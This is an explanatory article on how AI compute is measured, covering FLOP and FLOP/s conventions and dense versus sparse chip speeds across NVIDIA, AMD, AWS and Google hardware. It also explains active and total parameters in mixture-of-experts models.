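# How AI compute is counted: sparse and dense chip speeds, active and total parameters

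## What is being counted when people speak of AI compute?

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the arithmetic that computers perform to train and run a model, and by extension the chips that perform it. Nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplication and addition. A modern AI model is a neural network, which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer, which does much the same. The stored numbers are the model's parameters, and those used as multipliers are its weights. Training adjusts the parameters using a large body of examples, and inference means running the finished model. A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and performs the arithmetic for every token.

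How people count AI compute now affects chip purchases, model comparisons and regulation. Buyers compare chips by their operations per second, which the chip maker Qualcomm (2024) presents as a standard yardstick for AI performance. Analysts compare models by the number of operations used to train them. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles such estimates, treats these counts as essential to any accurate comparison. Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) compares two government thresholds for training. European oversight begins at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. US export controls on chips instead use speed, adjusted for the size in bits of the numbers the chip works on. The training thresholds therefore apply to an amount of work, usually abbreviated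 FLOPs, while the export controls apply to a rate, usually abbreviated FLOPS.

### Work and speed

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, some digits together with an exponent, so that one format can hold both very large and very small values. One multiplication or one addition of such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The FLOP measures an amount of work. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a machine gets through it. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook by researchers at Google DeepMind, connects them in the obvious way:

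time = FLOP ÷ FLOP/s

A job of 10^15 FLOP takes ten seconds on a machine that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s. Two such machines sharing the job perfectly take five seconds, but the job is still 10^15 FLOP. Epoch AI compares reporting training in "GPU-days" (days of work by one chip) to measuring a journey in days of travel, where the distance can't be worked out without knowing whether the traveller walked or drove.

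Many writers use "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP and "FLOPS" for the speed, but many others do not. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practitioner's guide to the terms, attributes errors of a factor of ten to this inconsistency when people compare papers or read a chip's specifications. Even NVIDIA, a chip maker, is inconsistent. Its *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the work in a multiplication in "FLOPS", while its *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the speed of a chip in "TFLOPS", where T stands for a trillion. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends FLOP for the work and FLOP/s for the speed. A petaflop/s-day is also a unit of work, although its name sounds like a speed. It is the work that a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 10^20.

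### Why one multiply-accumulate counts as two

The step that neural networks repeat most often is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, D = A × B + C. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate. By convention it counts as two operations, one for the multiplication and one for the addition, although chips have circuits that do it as a single instruction and it could reasonably be counted as one. US regulation also uses this convention. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) includes a factor of 2 in its formula for chip performance and explains it as an industry convention for datasheets.

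Not everyone counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, notes in a blog post that a trillion multiply-accumulates per second may appear as either one or two trillion operations per second, depending on the definition. Epoch AI found that some profilers (programs that tally a model's operations) count a multiply-accumulate as one. Either definition works if it is used throughout. But someone who takes a model's work from such a profiler and a chip's speed from a datasheet that counts two will expect the job to finish in half the time it needs.

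A small matrix multiplication shows where the counts come from. Suppose that each of two tokens arrives as a row of three numbers, and that a layer turns each row into two outputs by means of six weights:

```
  inputs        weights       outputs

 1  2  3         1  0          5  11
 4  5  6    ×    2  1    =    14  23
                 0  3
```

The output at the top left is 1×1 + 2×2 + 3×0 = 5, which takes three multiply-accumulates if the running total starts at zero. The four outputs therefore take twelve multiply-accumulates, or 24 FLOP. When the first matrix has M rows and K columns and the second has K rows and N columns, the product has M × N entries, each needing K multiply-accumulates. The total is therefore 2MNK FLOP, the formula that NVIDIA derives in its guide to matrix multiplication. Strictly, the first product in each sum has nothing to be added to, so each entry needs only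 K − 1 additions and the exact count is MN(2K − 1), or 20 FLOP here. *All About Rooflines* mentions this correction and reasonably drops it. The correction removes a sixth of the total when K = 3 but only one part in two thousand when K = 1,000, and real models have rows with thousands of entries.

The formula depends only on the sizes of the matrices, so multiplying by either of the two zeros among the weights counts as much as multiplying by the 3. Each of the six weights is used in one multiply-accumulate per token, which counts as two FLOP. Applied to a whole network, this gives Epoch AI's rule of thumb that one forward pass (one trip through the network) takes about twice as many operations as there are parameters. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, takes roughly twice as many as the forward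 pass. The rule overestimates the work for embedding tables, which convert each token into a list of numbers by looking it up and can hold many parameters without needing any arithmetic. It underestimates the work for some image networks, which apply the same few parameters repeatedly.

The usual FLOP count includes only the operations the mathematics requires, and a chip may perform more. Graphics chips split a large matrix into blocks of fixed size and process each block in full, even if it is mostly empty. In an example from NVIDIA, a matrix that extends slightly past a block boundary requires 0.39% more operations than one that fits exactly, but the chip performs 50% more.

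### Peak rates and precision

A chip's advertised speed comes from its design. NVIDIA's recipe is to take the multiply-accumulates that one processing unit completes per tick of the chip's clock, double the number to get operations, and multiply by the number of units and by the ticks per second. An imaginary chip with 100 units, each completing 1,000 multiply-accumulates per tick, and a clock of a billion ticks per second would reach

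1,000 × 2 × 100 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s,

or 200 TFLOP/s. This is its peak rate, the speed it could reach in theory if every arithmetic unit were always busy.

A chip's arithmetic units are seldom fully used, because the chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. When it multiplies a matrix by a single row of inputs, it fetches every weight for only two operations, and according to NVIDIA, memory is always the limit in such cases. A large batch of tokens uses the arithmetic units better, because the chip can apply each fetched weight to many rows. In their MIT lecture *Memory and Evaluation Metrics*, Emer and Sze (2026) warn students that the number of operations does not translate directly into speed or energy use. By their figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules, while reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640.

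The peak rate also depends on precision, the number of bits in which the chip holds each number. Fewer bits mean coarser numbers, but also smaller circuits and less data to move. In the same lecture, multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2 picojoules against 3.1 for two 32-bit ones. Some circuits are convertible. Cadence describes a multiply-accumulate unit that can perform either one 16-bit operation or two 8-bit operations with the same hardware, which doubles the headline figure. If the imaginary chip had units of this kind, it might offer 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 400 trillion at 8 and 800 trillion at 4. (Where the numbers are integers the operations are no longer floating-point ones, and makers write TOPS, trillions of operations per second.)

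A matrix multiplication takes 2MNK operations at any precision, and lowering the precision only raises the rate at which the chip performs them. Cadence objects to the resulting comparisons because eight 2-bit operations are no substitute for one 16-bit operation. The objection is fair, since whether a model can tolerate the coarser numbers depends on the model and can't be determined from the chip's speed. A peak rate therefore means little unless its precision is also given. One way to compare rates at different precisions is to multiply each rate by the number of bits. For the imaginary chip this gives 3,200 every time (200 × 16, 400 × 8, 800 × 4), and US export rules use a measure of this type.

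### Sparse weights

A matrix is sparse when many of its entries are zero, and dense otherwise. In the example above, two of the six weights are zero. Each weight is used once for each of the two tokens, so four of the twelve multiply-accumulates add nothing to the outputs. A chip that can detect the zeros could skip those four and produce the same outputs with eight.

The chip has performed 16 operations, but the formula counts 24 for the multiplication. If the maker counts all 24 when stating the chip's speed, the figure is one and a half times what it would be if only the 16 were counted. If half the weights were zero, the stated speed would double. A rate that includes skipped multiplications is called a sparse rate, while a dense rate assumes that the chip carries out every multiplication, including those by zero. Skipping takes extra circuitry, and some chips can do it only where the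 zeros follow a set pattern, with at least two in every four neighbouring weights.

Trained models usually contain few exact zeros. Engineers create them by pruning, which means removing weights the model can do without. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of pruning, which remove whole neurons or filters, weights in regular blocks or patterns, or individual weights anywhere in the model. The third kind gives engineers the most freedom but is the hardest for hardware to handle. An earlier survey, *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), explains that the system may have to store the positions of the remaining weights as well as their values. With all three kinds, the zeros stay in the same places for every input.

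### Sparse use of experts

The word is also used, in a sense unrelated to zeros, to describe mixture-of-experts models. In a standard language model, each layer has an attention part, which lets tokens draw on one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward part with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives two as the typical number picked. The layer sums the outputs of the chosen experts, and the other experts are not run for that token.

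Consider a toy layer with eight experts, two of them in use for any one token. Let each token be a list of 500 numbers. Each expert consists of two matrices, one of 500 × 1,000 weights and one of 1,000 × 500, which makes a million parameters. The attention part has four matrices of 500 × 500, another million, and the router needs 500 weights per expert, or 4,000. At two FLOP per parameter used (and ignoring the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which involve no parameters), the layer looks like this:

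| Part of the layer | Parameters stored | Parameters used for one token | FLOP for one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Router | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Eight experts | 8,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Whole layer | 9,004,000 | 3,004,000 | 6,008,000 |

The layer has about nine million total parameters and three million active parameters. Applying the two-FLOP rule to the total would give 18 million FLOP per token, three times too many. Only a quarter of the experts are in use, but the factor is three rather than four because every token passes through the attention part. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's sparsity as the share of experts that a token does not use, (E − K)/E for E experts of which K are active. The toy layer's sparsity is therefore 75%, while 67% of its parameters are idle.

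The next token may go to two other experts, and a long text will probably use all eight. The computer must therefore keep all nine million parameters in memory, even though the arithmetic for each token involves only three million. The design is attractive because a developer can enlarge the model without increasing the work per token. In a family of small experimental models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), active parameters stay at 81.8 million while the total rises to 764.6 million as experts are added. Some 2024 models had eight experts per layer and used two for each token, and *MoRE* (2026) reports a trend since then towards many more experts per layer, of which each token uses only a small share. However, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that routing produces irregular patterns of memory access that poorly suit chips built for dense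 multiplication, and that keeping any one expert from becoming a bottleneck is a research problem.

The literature does not consistently separate the two meanings of "sparsity". *Sparsity in Deep Learning* puts fixed zeros in one class and "conditional computation", where the model chooses a path for each input, in another. But *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) uses "weight sparsity" for the selection of a few experts out of many, while a chip designer would use the same phrase for zeros in a matrix. The difference matters when a mixture-of-experts model runs on a chip with a sparse rate. The matrices inside the two chosen experts are dense, so a chip that skips zeros has almost none to skip, and the model runs at the dense rate unless someone has also pruned its weights. If an engineer pruned half the weights in every expert of the toy layer,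 a suitable chip could skip two million of the four million expert operations per token, and the layer would be sparse in both senses.

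## Why do data sheets show a speed twice the ordinary one?

Since 2020, NVIDIA's data-centre chips have had circuits that skip multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, a pattern known as 2:4 sparsity. On most of these chips, the advertised sparse rate, which includes the skipped multiplications, is twice the dense rate. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. A model without the required zeros can reach at most half that, about 989 TFLOP/s.

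### How 2:4 sparsity works

In *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues at NVIDIA explain why the company chose the rigid 2:4 pattern. Engineers can remove more than 90% of some networks' weights without losing accuracy if they can remove them from any position, but the pruned network then runs hardly any faster, and sometimes slower. The remaining weights sit at irregular positions, which slows memory access, and recording the position of a single 8-bit weight can take 16 bits or more. Removing whole channels leaves smaller dense matrices that any chip handles well, but in one image network, doubling the speed this way lowered accuracy by about 1.5%. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that lets engineers choose which two weights to keep in each group of four, while every group has the same compressed size, which suits the hardware.

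Suppose that a trained layer contains the neighbouring weights 7, 1, −2 and 5, and that the inputs they multiply are 2, 4, 1 and 3. In the simplest version of the method, an engineer sets the two weights closest to zero to exactly zero. The chip then stores and multiplies only what is left:

```
trained weights       7    1   -2    5
after pruning         7    0    0    5
stored values         7    5
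stored positions      0    3            (two bits each: 00 and 11)
inputs                2    4    1    3
inputs selected       2    3
output                7×2 + 5×3 = 29
```

Each stored position takes two bits, enough to distinguish four places. Four 16-bit weights normally occupy 64 bits, while the compressed group occupies 36 (two 16-bit weights and two 2-bit positions), a saving of 44%. With 8-bit weights, the saving is 38%. A group with three or four zeros still takes up two slots, so zeros beyond the required half bring no further gain.

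During the multiplication, the chip reads the stored positions and picks out the inputs at those positions. It performs two multiply-accumulates for the group instead of four. Doing all four would give exactly the same result, because the two skipped products are zero. Before pruning, the output was 14 + 4 − 2 + 15 = 31, so removing the two weights changed it slightly. The network needs further training to make up for many such changes.

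An arithmetic unit that completes four multiply-accumulates per clock tick needs two ticks for a dense row of eight weights. After 2:4 pruning, only four weights remain in the row, so the unit finishes in one tick. It still performs four multiply-accumulates per tick, but if the maker also counts the four skipped operations, the stated rate is eight per tick.

Counting this way is reasonable because the 2MNK formula also counts the zeros, so dividing its result by the sparse rate gives the right time for a pruned layer. For a layer with a million weight positions, half of them pruned, the formula gives two million FLOP per token, of which the chip performs one million. Dividing two million by the sparse rate gives the same time as dividing one million by the dense rate. Dividing the one million by the sparse rate, or using the sparse rate for a model that hasn't been pruned, makes the job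 look twice as fast as it can be.

### From 312 to 624 on the A100

The A100 was the first NVIDIA chip with this feature, and NVIDIA (2020) gives enough detail to derive its 16-bit rates. The chip has 108 processors, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. Each contains four Tensor Cores, units built for multiplying matrices, and one Tensor Core completes 256 multiply-accumulates per tick. A processor therefore completes 1,024 per tick, or 2,048 operations. At the chip's boost clock of 1.41 billion ticks per second, the peak is

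108 × 2,048 × 1.41 × 10^9 = 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s,

or 312 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's specification table gives this figure first and 624 beside it, with a footnote that describes the larger number as "effective" TFLOPS using sparsity. The processors, the clock and the multiply-accumulates per tick are the same for both. The extra factor of two comes entirely from the skipped multiplications.

NVIDIA also used the sparse rate to compare the A100 with its predecessor, the V100. At 16 bits the V100 reached 125 TFLOP/s, so the A100 was 2.5 times as fast, "increasing to 5x with sparsity". For programs that work with 32-bit numbers, NVIDIA announced a speed-up of 20 times. In NVIDIA's table, the A100 was 1.25 times as fast with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on both chips (19.5 TFLOP/s against 15.7). Switching to TF32, a format with the range of a 32-bit number but the precision of a 16-bit one, multiplied the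 A100's rate by eight. Sparsity then doubled that rate, giving 1.25 × 8 × 2 = 20. Most programmers could get the factor of eight without changing their code, but the factor of two from sparsity required a pruned model.

### Which figure leads on later chips

NVIDIA has since changed how it presents these speeds several times. The table gives the speed of a single chip. NVIDIA often quotes the total for a rack of 72 chips or a "superchip" containing two, and dividing that total by the number of chips gives the figure in the table.

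| Chip and precision | Dense, TFLOP/s | Sparse, TFLOP/s | What NVIDIA prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 624 | Both, dense first, with a footnote on the sparse rate |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 | Sparse only, with an asterisk |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 | Sparse only, with an asterisk |
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 2,500 | 5,000 | Sparse only |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 5,000 | 10,000 | Sparse only |
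| Blackwell, 4-bit | 10,000 | 20,000 | Both, sparse first |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit | 15,000 | 20,000 | Both, in either order |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | none given | Dense only |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | none given | Dense only |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 50,000 | Dense for "training", sparse for "inference" |

On the H100 data sheet, the asterisk is explained below the table: "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." Anyone who copies a number without its asterisk loses this warning. The University of Tübingen rightly repeats both the figures and the warning in its computing cluster guide. A rate should be labeled with both its precision and whether it is sparse or dense. The H100's sparse rate at 16 bits and its dense rate at 8 bits are both 1,979 TFLOPS, so the number alone could refer to either.

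For Blackwell, the next generation, NVIDIA's page on the GB200 rack lists two speeds at 4 bits, 1,440 and 720 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is a thousand TFLOP/s), but only one at 8 bits, 720 PFLOP/s. The rack has 72 chips, so the 8-bit speed is 10 PFLOP/s per chip. A table in NVIDIA's technical post on Blackwell Ultra lists 10 PFLOP/s as the sparse speed and 5 PFLOP/s as the dense speed.

On the product page for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, NVIDIA labels the 8-bit and 16-bit figures as dense rather than sparse. The Blackwell page lists 10 PFLOP/s at 16 bits for a superchip and the Rubin page lists 8, which looks like a drop, but the dense speed rose from 5 PFLOP/s to 8.

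The labels are not always reliable either. On its page for the DGX GB300, a system with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, NVIDIA lists 720 PFLOP/s at 8 bits and marks the figure "Without sparsity". That is almost certainly twice the dense speed. NVIDIA also describes Blackwell Ultra's dense 4-bit rate of 15 PFLOP/s as three times its 8-bit rate, which implies a dense 8-bit rate of 5 PFLOP/s per chip, or 360 PFLOP/s for the system.

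Lower precision contributes even more than sparsity to speed comparisons between chip generations. NVIDIA states that Blackwell Ultra is 7.5 times as fast as the H100, which is Blackwell Ultra's 15 PFLOP/s at 4 bits divided by the H100's 2 PFLOP/s at 8 bits. Both rates are dense, but with both chips at 8 bits, Blackwell Ultra is only 2.5 times as fast. Comparing Rubin's sparse 4-bit rate with the A100's dense 16-bit rate would use every available multiplier and give a factor of 160. That is the product of 12.8 from better hardware at 16 bits, 8.75 from the move from 16 bits to 4, and 1.43 from sparsity.

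### Two chips that do not double

Blackwell Ultra's sparse rate at 4 bits is 20 petaflops, only a third higher than its dense rate of 15. The ordinary Blackwell chip had a sparse rate of 20 and a dense rate of 10, so NVIDIA raised the dense rate by half and left the sparse rate unchanged. The figures NVIDIA lists for the full GB300 rack, 1,440 sparse and 1,080 dense, match the rates for 72 of these chips.

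*Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, explains this as a response to customers. Programmers had mostly ignored 2:4 sparsity, so NVIDIA focused on dense arithmetic. (AMD went further and dropped structured sparsity for several low-precision formats on one of its chips to save space.) The usual advice to halve the advertised figure fails here, because half of 20 is 10 and the dense rate is 15.

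Rubin has a 4-bit figure of 35 PFLOP/s for training and one of 50 for inference. NVIDIA's footnotes call the training figure a dense specification and the inference figure a sparse one, so the names of the tasks stand for two ways of counting. A dense model doesn't run at 50 merely because it is serving users rather than being trained. The details that Chu and colleagues give for the chip allow a check of the lower figure. Rubin has 224 processors, each completing 32,768 4-bit multiply-accumulates per tick, and a clock of 2.38 billion ticks per second:

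224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 × 10^9 = 3.49 × 10^16 FLOP/s,

or 35 PFLOP/s. Doubling this would give 70, so the 50 is neither the dense rate nor twice the dense rate.

Most accounts of the chip nevertheless lead with the higher number. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* identifies 50 sparse PFLOPS as NVIDIA's headline figure. NVIDIA's marketing describes Rubin as five times as fast as Blackwell, a claim that Chu and colleagues trace to a comparison of Rubin's sparse 50 PFLOPS with Blackwell's dense 10 PFLOPS. SiliconANGLE (2026) set the same two numbers side by side in its report on the launch. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast if both rates are dense and 2.5 times as fast if both are sparse. NVIDIA also uses the sparse rate for whole data centres. It rates a site with 40,000 Rubin chips at 2 ZFLOPS (2 × 10^21 FLOP/s) for 4-bit inference, which is 40,000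 times the chip's sparse rate and compares with 1.4 ZFLOPS at the dense rate.

### One petaflop on a desk

NVIDIA advertises its DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, with a speed of 1 petaflop, or 1,000 TFLOP/s. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark*, a developer considering one for robotics work asked for its speeds at 16 and 32 bits, with and without sparsity. The first reply linked to an NVIDIA blog post that did not give them. Another user then ran a benchmark, measured 427 TFLOP/s at 4 bits and 213 at 16, and guessed that the advertised figure might come from all the chip's different cores working together.

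The developer who had asked the question worked out that the dense 4-bit rate is about 500 TFLOP/s and that NVIDIA's 1,000 is the sparse rate. A short reply in another thread, *1PFLOP*, confirms that the petaflop assumes 4-bit numbers with sparsity enabled. For 16-bit arithmetic without a pruned model, the measured speed was about a fifth of the advertised one. The developer would have preferred a white paper from NVIDIA to the guesswork.

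The GB10 chip can reach the claimed petaflop. The forum post *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)* describes a test program that multiplies small blocks of numbers already held inside the chip, so it spends no time fetching data from memory. The program reached about 511 TFLOP/s dense and between 1,014 and 1,022 sparse. Other owners who ran it at normal clock speeds got between 973 and 1,008 sparse, almost exactly twice their dense results. Programmers can miss this speed by using an alternative instruction that stores each 4-bit number in a full byte. That instruction runs at half speed, so its sparse rate is the same 511 TFLOP/s as the faster instruction's dense rate.

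Useful work reaches much less. A complete matrix multiplication, with data coming from memory, peaked at about 375 TFLOP/s dense. Another owner asked how much of the chip's speed was in use while a mixture-of-experts model with three billion active parameters generated up to 120 tokens per second. At two FLOP per active parameter, the answer is

2 × 3 × 10^9 × 120 = 7.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s,

or 0.72 TFLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the advertised rate. The chip has to read about 1.5 gigabytes of weights for every token, and its memory supplies 273 gigabytes per second, enough for about 180 tokens. Faster arithmetic would make almost no difference. By the post's estimate, the chip would have to process around 450 tokens at once before its dense arithmetic became the limit, and its sparse rate would require about twice as many. Long prompts and servers with many simultaneous users can supply such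 numbers, but one person waiting for a reply can't.

### What a model needs to reach the sparse rate

NVIDIA justifies printing the sparse rate on grounds of accuracy as well as hardware. It argued in 2020 that by the end of training only some of a network's weights matter to its output, and reported virtually no loss of accuracy from 2:4 pruning across dozens of networks. Mishra and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 76.1% before pruning and 76.2% after. BERT-large, a language model, scored 91.9 on a question-answering test both times.

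The exceptions included several compact image networks, which lost between one and four percentage points of accuracy until the engineers rearranged the columns of their weight matrices to spread large weights across different groups of four. A network for enlarging images also became noticeably worse (from 14.65 to 16.60 on a measure where lower is better). Even so, the results are good evidence that 2:4 pruning worked for the networks of the time. They are weaker evidence about current language models, since BERT-large has only about a third of a billion parameters.

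To keep the accuracy, Mishra and colleagues at NVIDIA trained each network normally, pruned it once, and then repeated the training with the zeros fixed in place, which doubled the training time. For some networks, repeating a short final stage was enough. BERT needed its long initial general training repeated, because its final task had too little data to restore the accuracy. General training usually accounts for most of the operations used to train a large language model, so a developer who had used 10^25 operations on it would have to plan for roughly as many again. The engineers did find shorter schedules that preserved accuracy, but the right settings differed from one network to the next.

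After pruning, the model still has to use the chip efficiently to get the higher speed. The sparse mode requires matrix dimensions in multiples of 16 or 32, depending on the precision, and in NVIDIA's tests on the A100, only large matrix multiplications ran nearly twice as fast. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* also gives a speedup of nearly two times. Pruning doesn't speed up the comparisons between tokens in a language model's attention layers, because they involve no weights.

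Training is harder to speed up than inference. The chip needs the zeros to lie along the direction in which it adds up the products. As *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains, the forward pass can meet this condition easily, but the backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix, in which rows have become columns. A small example shows the problem:

```
 weights                transposed

 3  5  0  0             3  2  4  1
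 2  1  0  0             5  1  6  2
 4  6  0  0             0  0  0  0
 1  2  0  0             0  0  0  0
```

Every row on the left has two zeros in its group of four, but the first two rows on the right have none, so the chip must process the right-hand matrix at the dense rate. The forward pass makes up about a third of the arithmetic in training. If it alone ran twice as fast, training would take five-sixths of the usual time, a speed-up of 1.2 times. Engineers can choose zeros that satisfy the pattern in both directions, but this leaves less freedom to keep the important weights. A training run that starts from random weights also has no finished network to prune. NVIDIA described faster training through sparsity as a research problem when it launched the A100.

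Few developers seem to have thought the effort worthwhile. Chu and colleagues call adoption minimal and blame losses of accuracy, especially at low precision. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, also for SemiAnalysis, that "nobody used it" because it meant pruning and retraining. That is the judgement of industry analysts, not a survey result, and it is probably too strong if taken literally. But it fits well with NVIDIA's decision to raise Blackwell Ultra's dense speed without raising its sparse speed. For a large language model trained or served on any NVIDIA chip up to Blackwell Ultra, the dense rate is the sensible assumption unless the developer reports otherwise.

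### Making the zeros at run time

Rubin's inference figure depends on a different use of the 2:4 pattern that requires no retraining. The chip applies the pattern to activations, the intermediate values that a network computes for each input, instead of to weights. While the model runs, the chip keeps two values in every group of four and drops the other two. Ibarra and colleagues describe this method in attention, where the chip computes token-comparison scores at the dense rate, then discards half of them so that the next multiplication can run in sparse mode. The method also works in the feed-forward layers, so a mixture-of-experts model with unpruned experts could benefit from it, which was not possible on earlier chips.

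In an early account from February 2026, Chu and colleagues wrote that Rubin would remove only true zeros, which would leave accuracy unchanged, and that its speed would depend on how many zeros were present. Later descriptions differ from this account but agree with one another. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference in August, NVIDIA's engineers said that Rubin uses a 2:4 format and skips values *near* zero. With pruned weights, the chip skips only multiplications that would have added nothing, but Rubin can also skip ones that would have slightly changed the result, and the 50 PFLOP/s figure counts these as done. The published descriptions don't explain the size of the gain. Ibarra and colleagues write that sparse multiplications run at twice the rate, which would suggest a peak of 70 PFLOP/s rather than 50.

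It is still uncertain whether models stay accurate under this treatment. In July, Ibarra and colleagues noted that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data, and that discarding half the attention scores was "not obviously free". They also examined the first Rubin results from CoreWeave, a cloud company that had tested the chips with the language model DeepSeek R1, and found no sign that it had used the feature. At the August conference, NVIDIA presented measurements in which sparse results stayed close to dense ones across several benchmarks. It said that most models need no changes and that operators can turn the feature on with a single setting. It also showed two nearly identical images, one generated with dense arithmetic and one with sparse, which ServeTheHome fairly called one handpicked data point. Because all of this evidence comes from the company selling the chips, someone buying Rubin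 for inference can plan on a 4-bit peak of 35 PFLOP/s but would have to test the additional 43% from sparsity on their own model.

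## Can the speeds of chips from different makers be compared?

They can, but rarely from the advertised figures alone. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in data-centre chips, rates its newest one at 40 PFLOP/s dense, while NVIDIA rates Rubin at 50 PFLOP/s sparse. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the graphics-chip market, reported the two numbers one after the other, which makes Rubin look a quarter faster. Tom's Hardware compared the dense rates, 40.26 PFLOP/s for AMD's chip and 35 for Rubin, and AMD's chip was 15% faster.

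### What each maker's figure counts

On its product page for this chip, the MI455X, AMD lists 40.3 PFLOP/s at 4 bits, 20.1 at 8 bits and 5 at 16 bits. It gives sparse rates only for 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers, on separate lines, and these are twice the dense rates. The design of the chip confirms that the headline figure is dense. The MI455X has 256 processors and a clock of 2.4 billion ticks per second, and according to Jon Peddie Research each processor performs 65,536 4-bit operations per tick:

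256 × 65,536 × 2.4 × 10^9 = 4.03 × 10^16 FLOP/s,

or 40.3 PFLOP/s, with no skipped multiplications in the count.

AMD was less consistent about the previous chip, the MI355X. A 2025 AMD data sheet lists 4-bit speeds of 20.1 PFLOP/s with sparsity and 10.1 without it, while the current product page lists only the 10.1. For a rack of 128 of these chips, AMD advertised up to 2.57 EFLOP/s (an EFLOP/s is a thousand PFLOP/s), with an asterisk leading to the words "With Sparsity". The rack's dense rate is 1.29 EFLOP/s. TechRadar (2025) rounded the advertised figure to 2.6 exaflops and left out the asterisk in an article comparing the rack with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin. AMD's new rack has 72 MI455X chips and a dense rate of 2.9 EFLOP/s. That is 13% more than the old rack's advertised rate with sparsity, but 2.25 times its dense rate, with little more than half as many chips.

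AMD's comparisons with NVIDIA's Rubin are sounder than those with its own earlier chip, the MI355X. In a July brochure, AMD (2026) claims that the MI455X is 15% faster than Rubin at 4 and 8 bits and 26% faster at 16. AMD specifies in a footnote on its web page for the series that the 4-bit comparison uses NVIDIA's dense figure. That is the right figure to use, but it also favours AMD, because the MI455X would be 19% slower if compared with Rubin's sparse rate. The brochure also claims more than four times the speed of the MI355X at 4, 8 and 16 bits. The product pages support a factor of four at 4 and 8 bits, but at 16 bits the dense rate only doubled, from 2.5 to 5 PFLOP/s. The 16-bit claim may come from dividing the new chip's sparse rate of 10.1 PFLOP/s by the old chip's dense rate, which gives about four.

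Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, designs its own chips, called Trainium. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) advertises a dense rate of 2.52 PFLOP/s at 8 bits for the Trainium3. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* (2025) also lists a sparse 16-bit rate of 2,517 TFLOP/s, which is 3.75 times the dense 16-bit rate of 671 TFLOP/s, rather than twice.

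The ratio is higher because the chip accepts more patterns of zeros than NVIDIA's chips do. Tom's Hardware lists seven, including 2:4 and also 1:4 and 4:16, which keep only a quarter of the weights. With those two, the chip can skip three of every four multiplications, and because the sparse speed counts the skipped ones, it can be four times the dense speed. Each of the chip's eight cores is rated at 79 TFLOP/s dense and 315 sparse, which is almost exactly four times as high. AWS's dense figure for the whole chip is slightly more than eight times 79, which lowers the ratio to 3.75. A model pruned to the 2:4 pattern lets the chip skip only half the multiplications, so it should reach about 1,340 TFLOP/s at most. To reach 2,517, a developer would have to remove three-quarters of the weights, and NVIDIA's accuracy tests of 2:4 pruning don't show that a model would remain accurate after that.

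Google usually advertises its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), by the pod, a group of several thousand linked chips. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists 42.5 EFLOP/s for a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips, or 4.6 PFLOP/s per chip. It doesn't state the precision, but the figure is usually quoted as an 8-bit rate. Google Cloud promises nearly three times as much compute per pod for its next training chip, the TPU 8t. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) lists 12.6 PFLOP/s per chip at 4 bits, and 9,600 such chips make 121 EFLOP/s, or 2.85 times Ironwood's total. Part of that gain probably comes from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. None of it seems to come from skipping zeros, since these published figures include no sparse rates.

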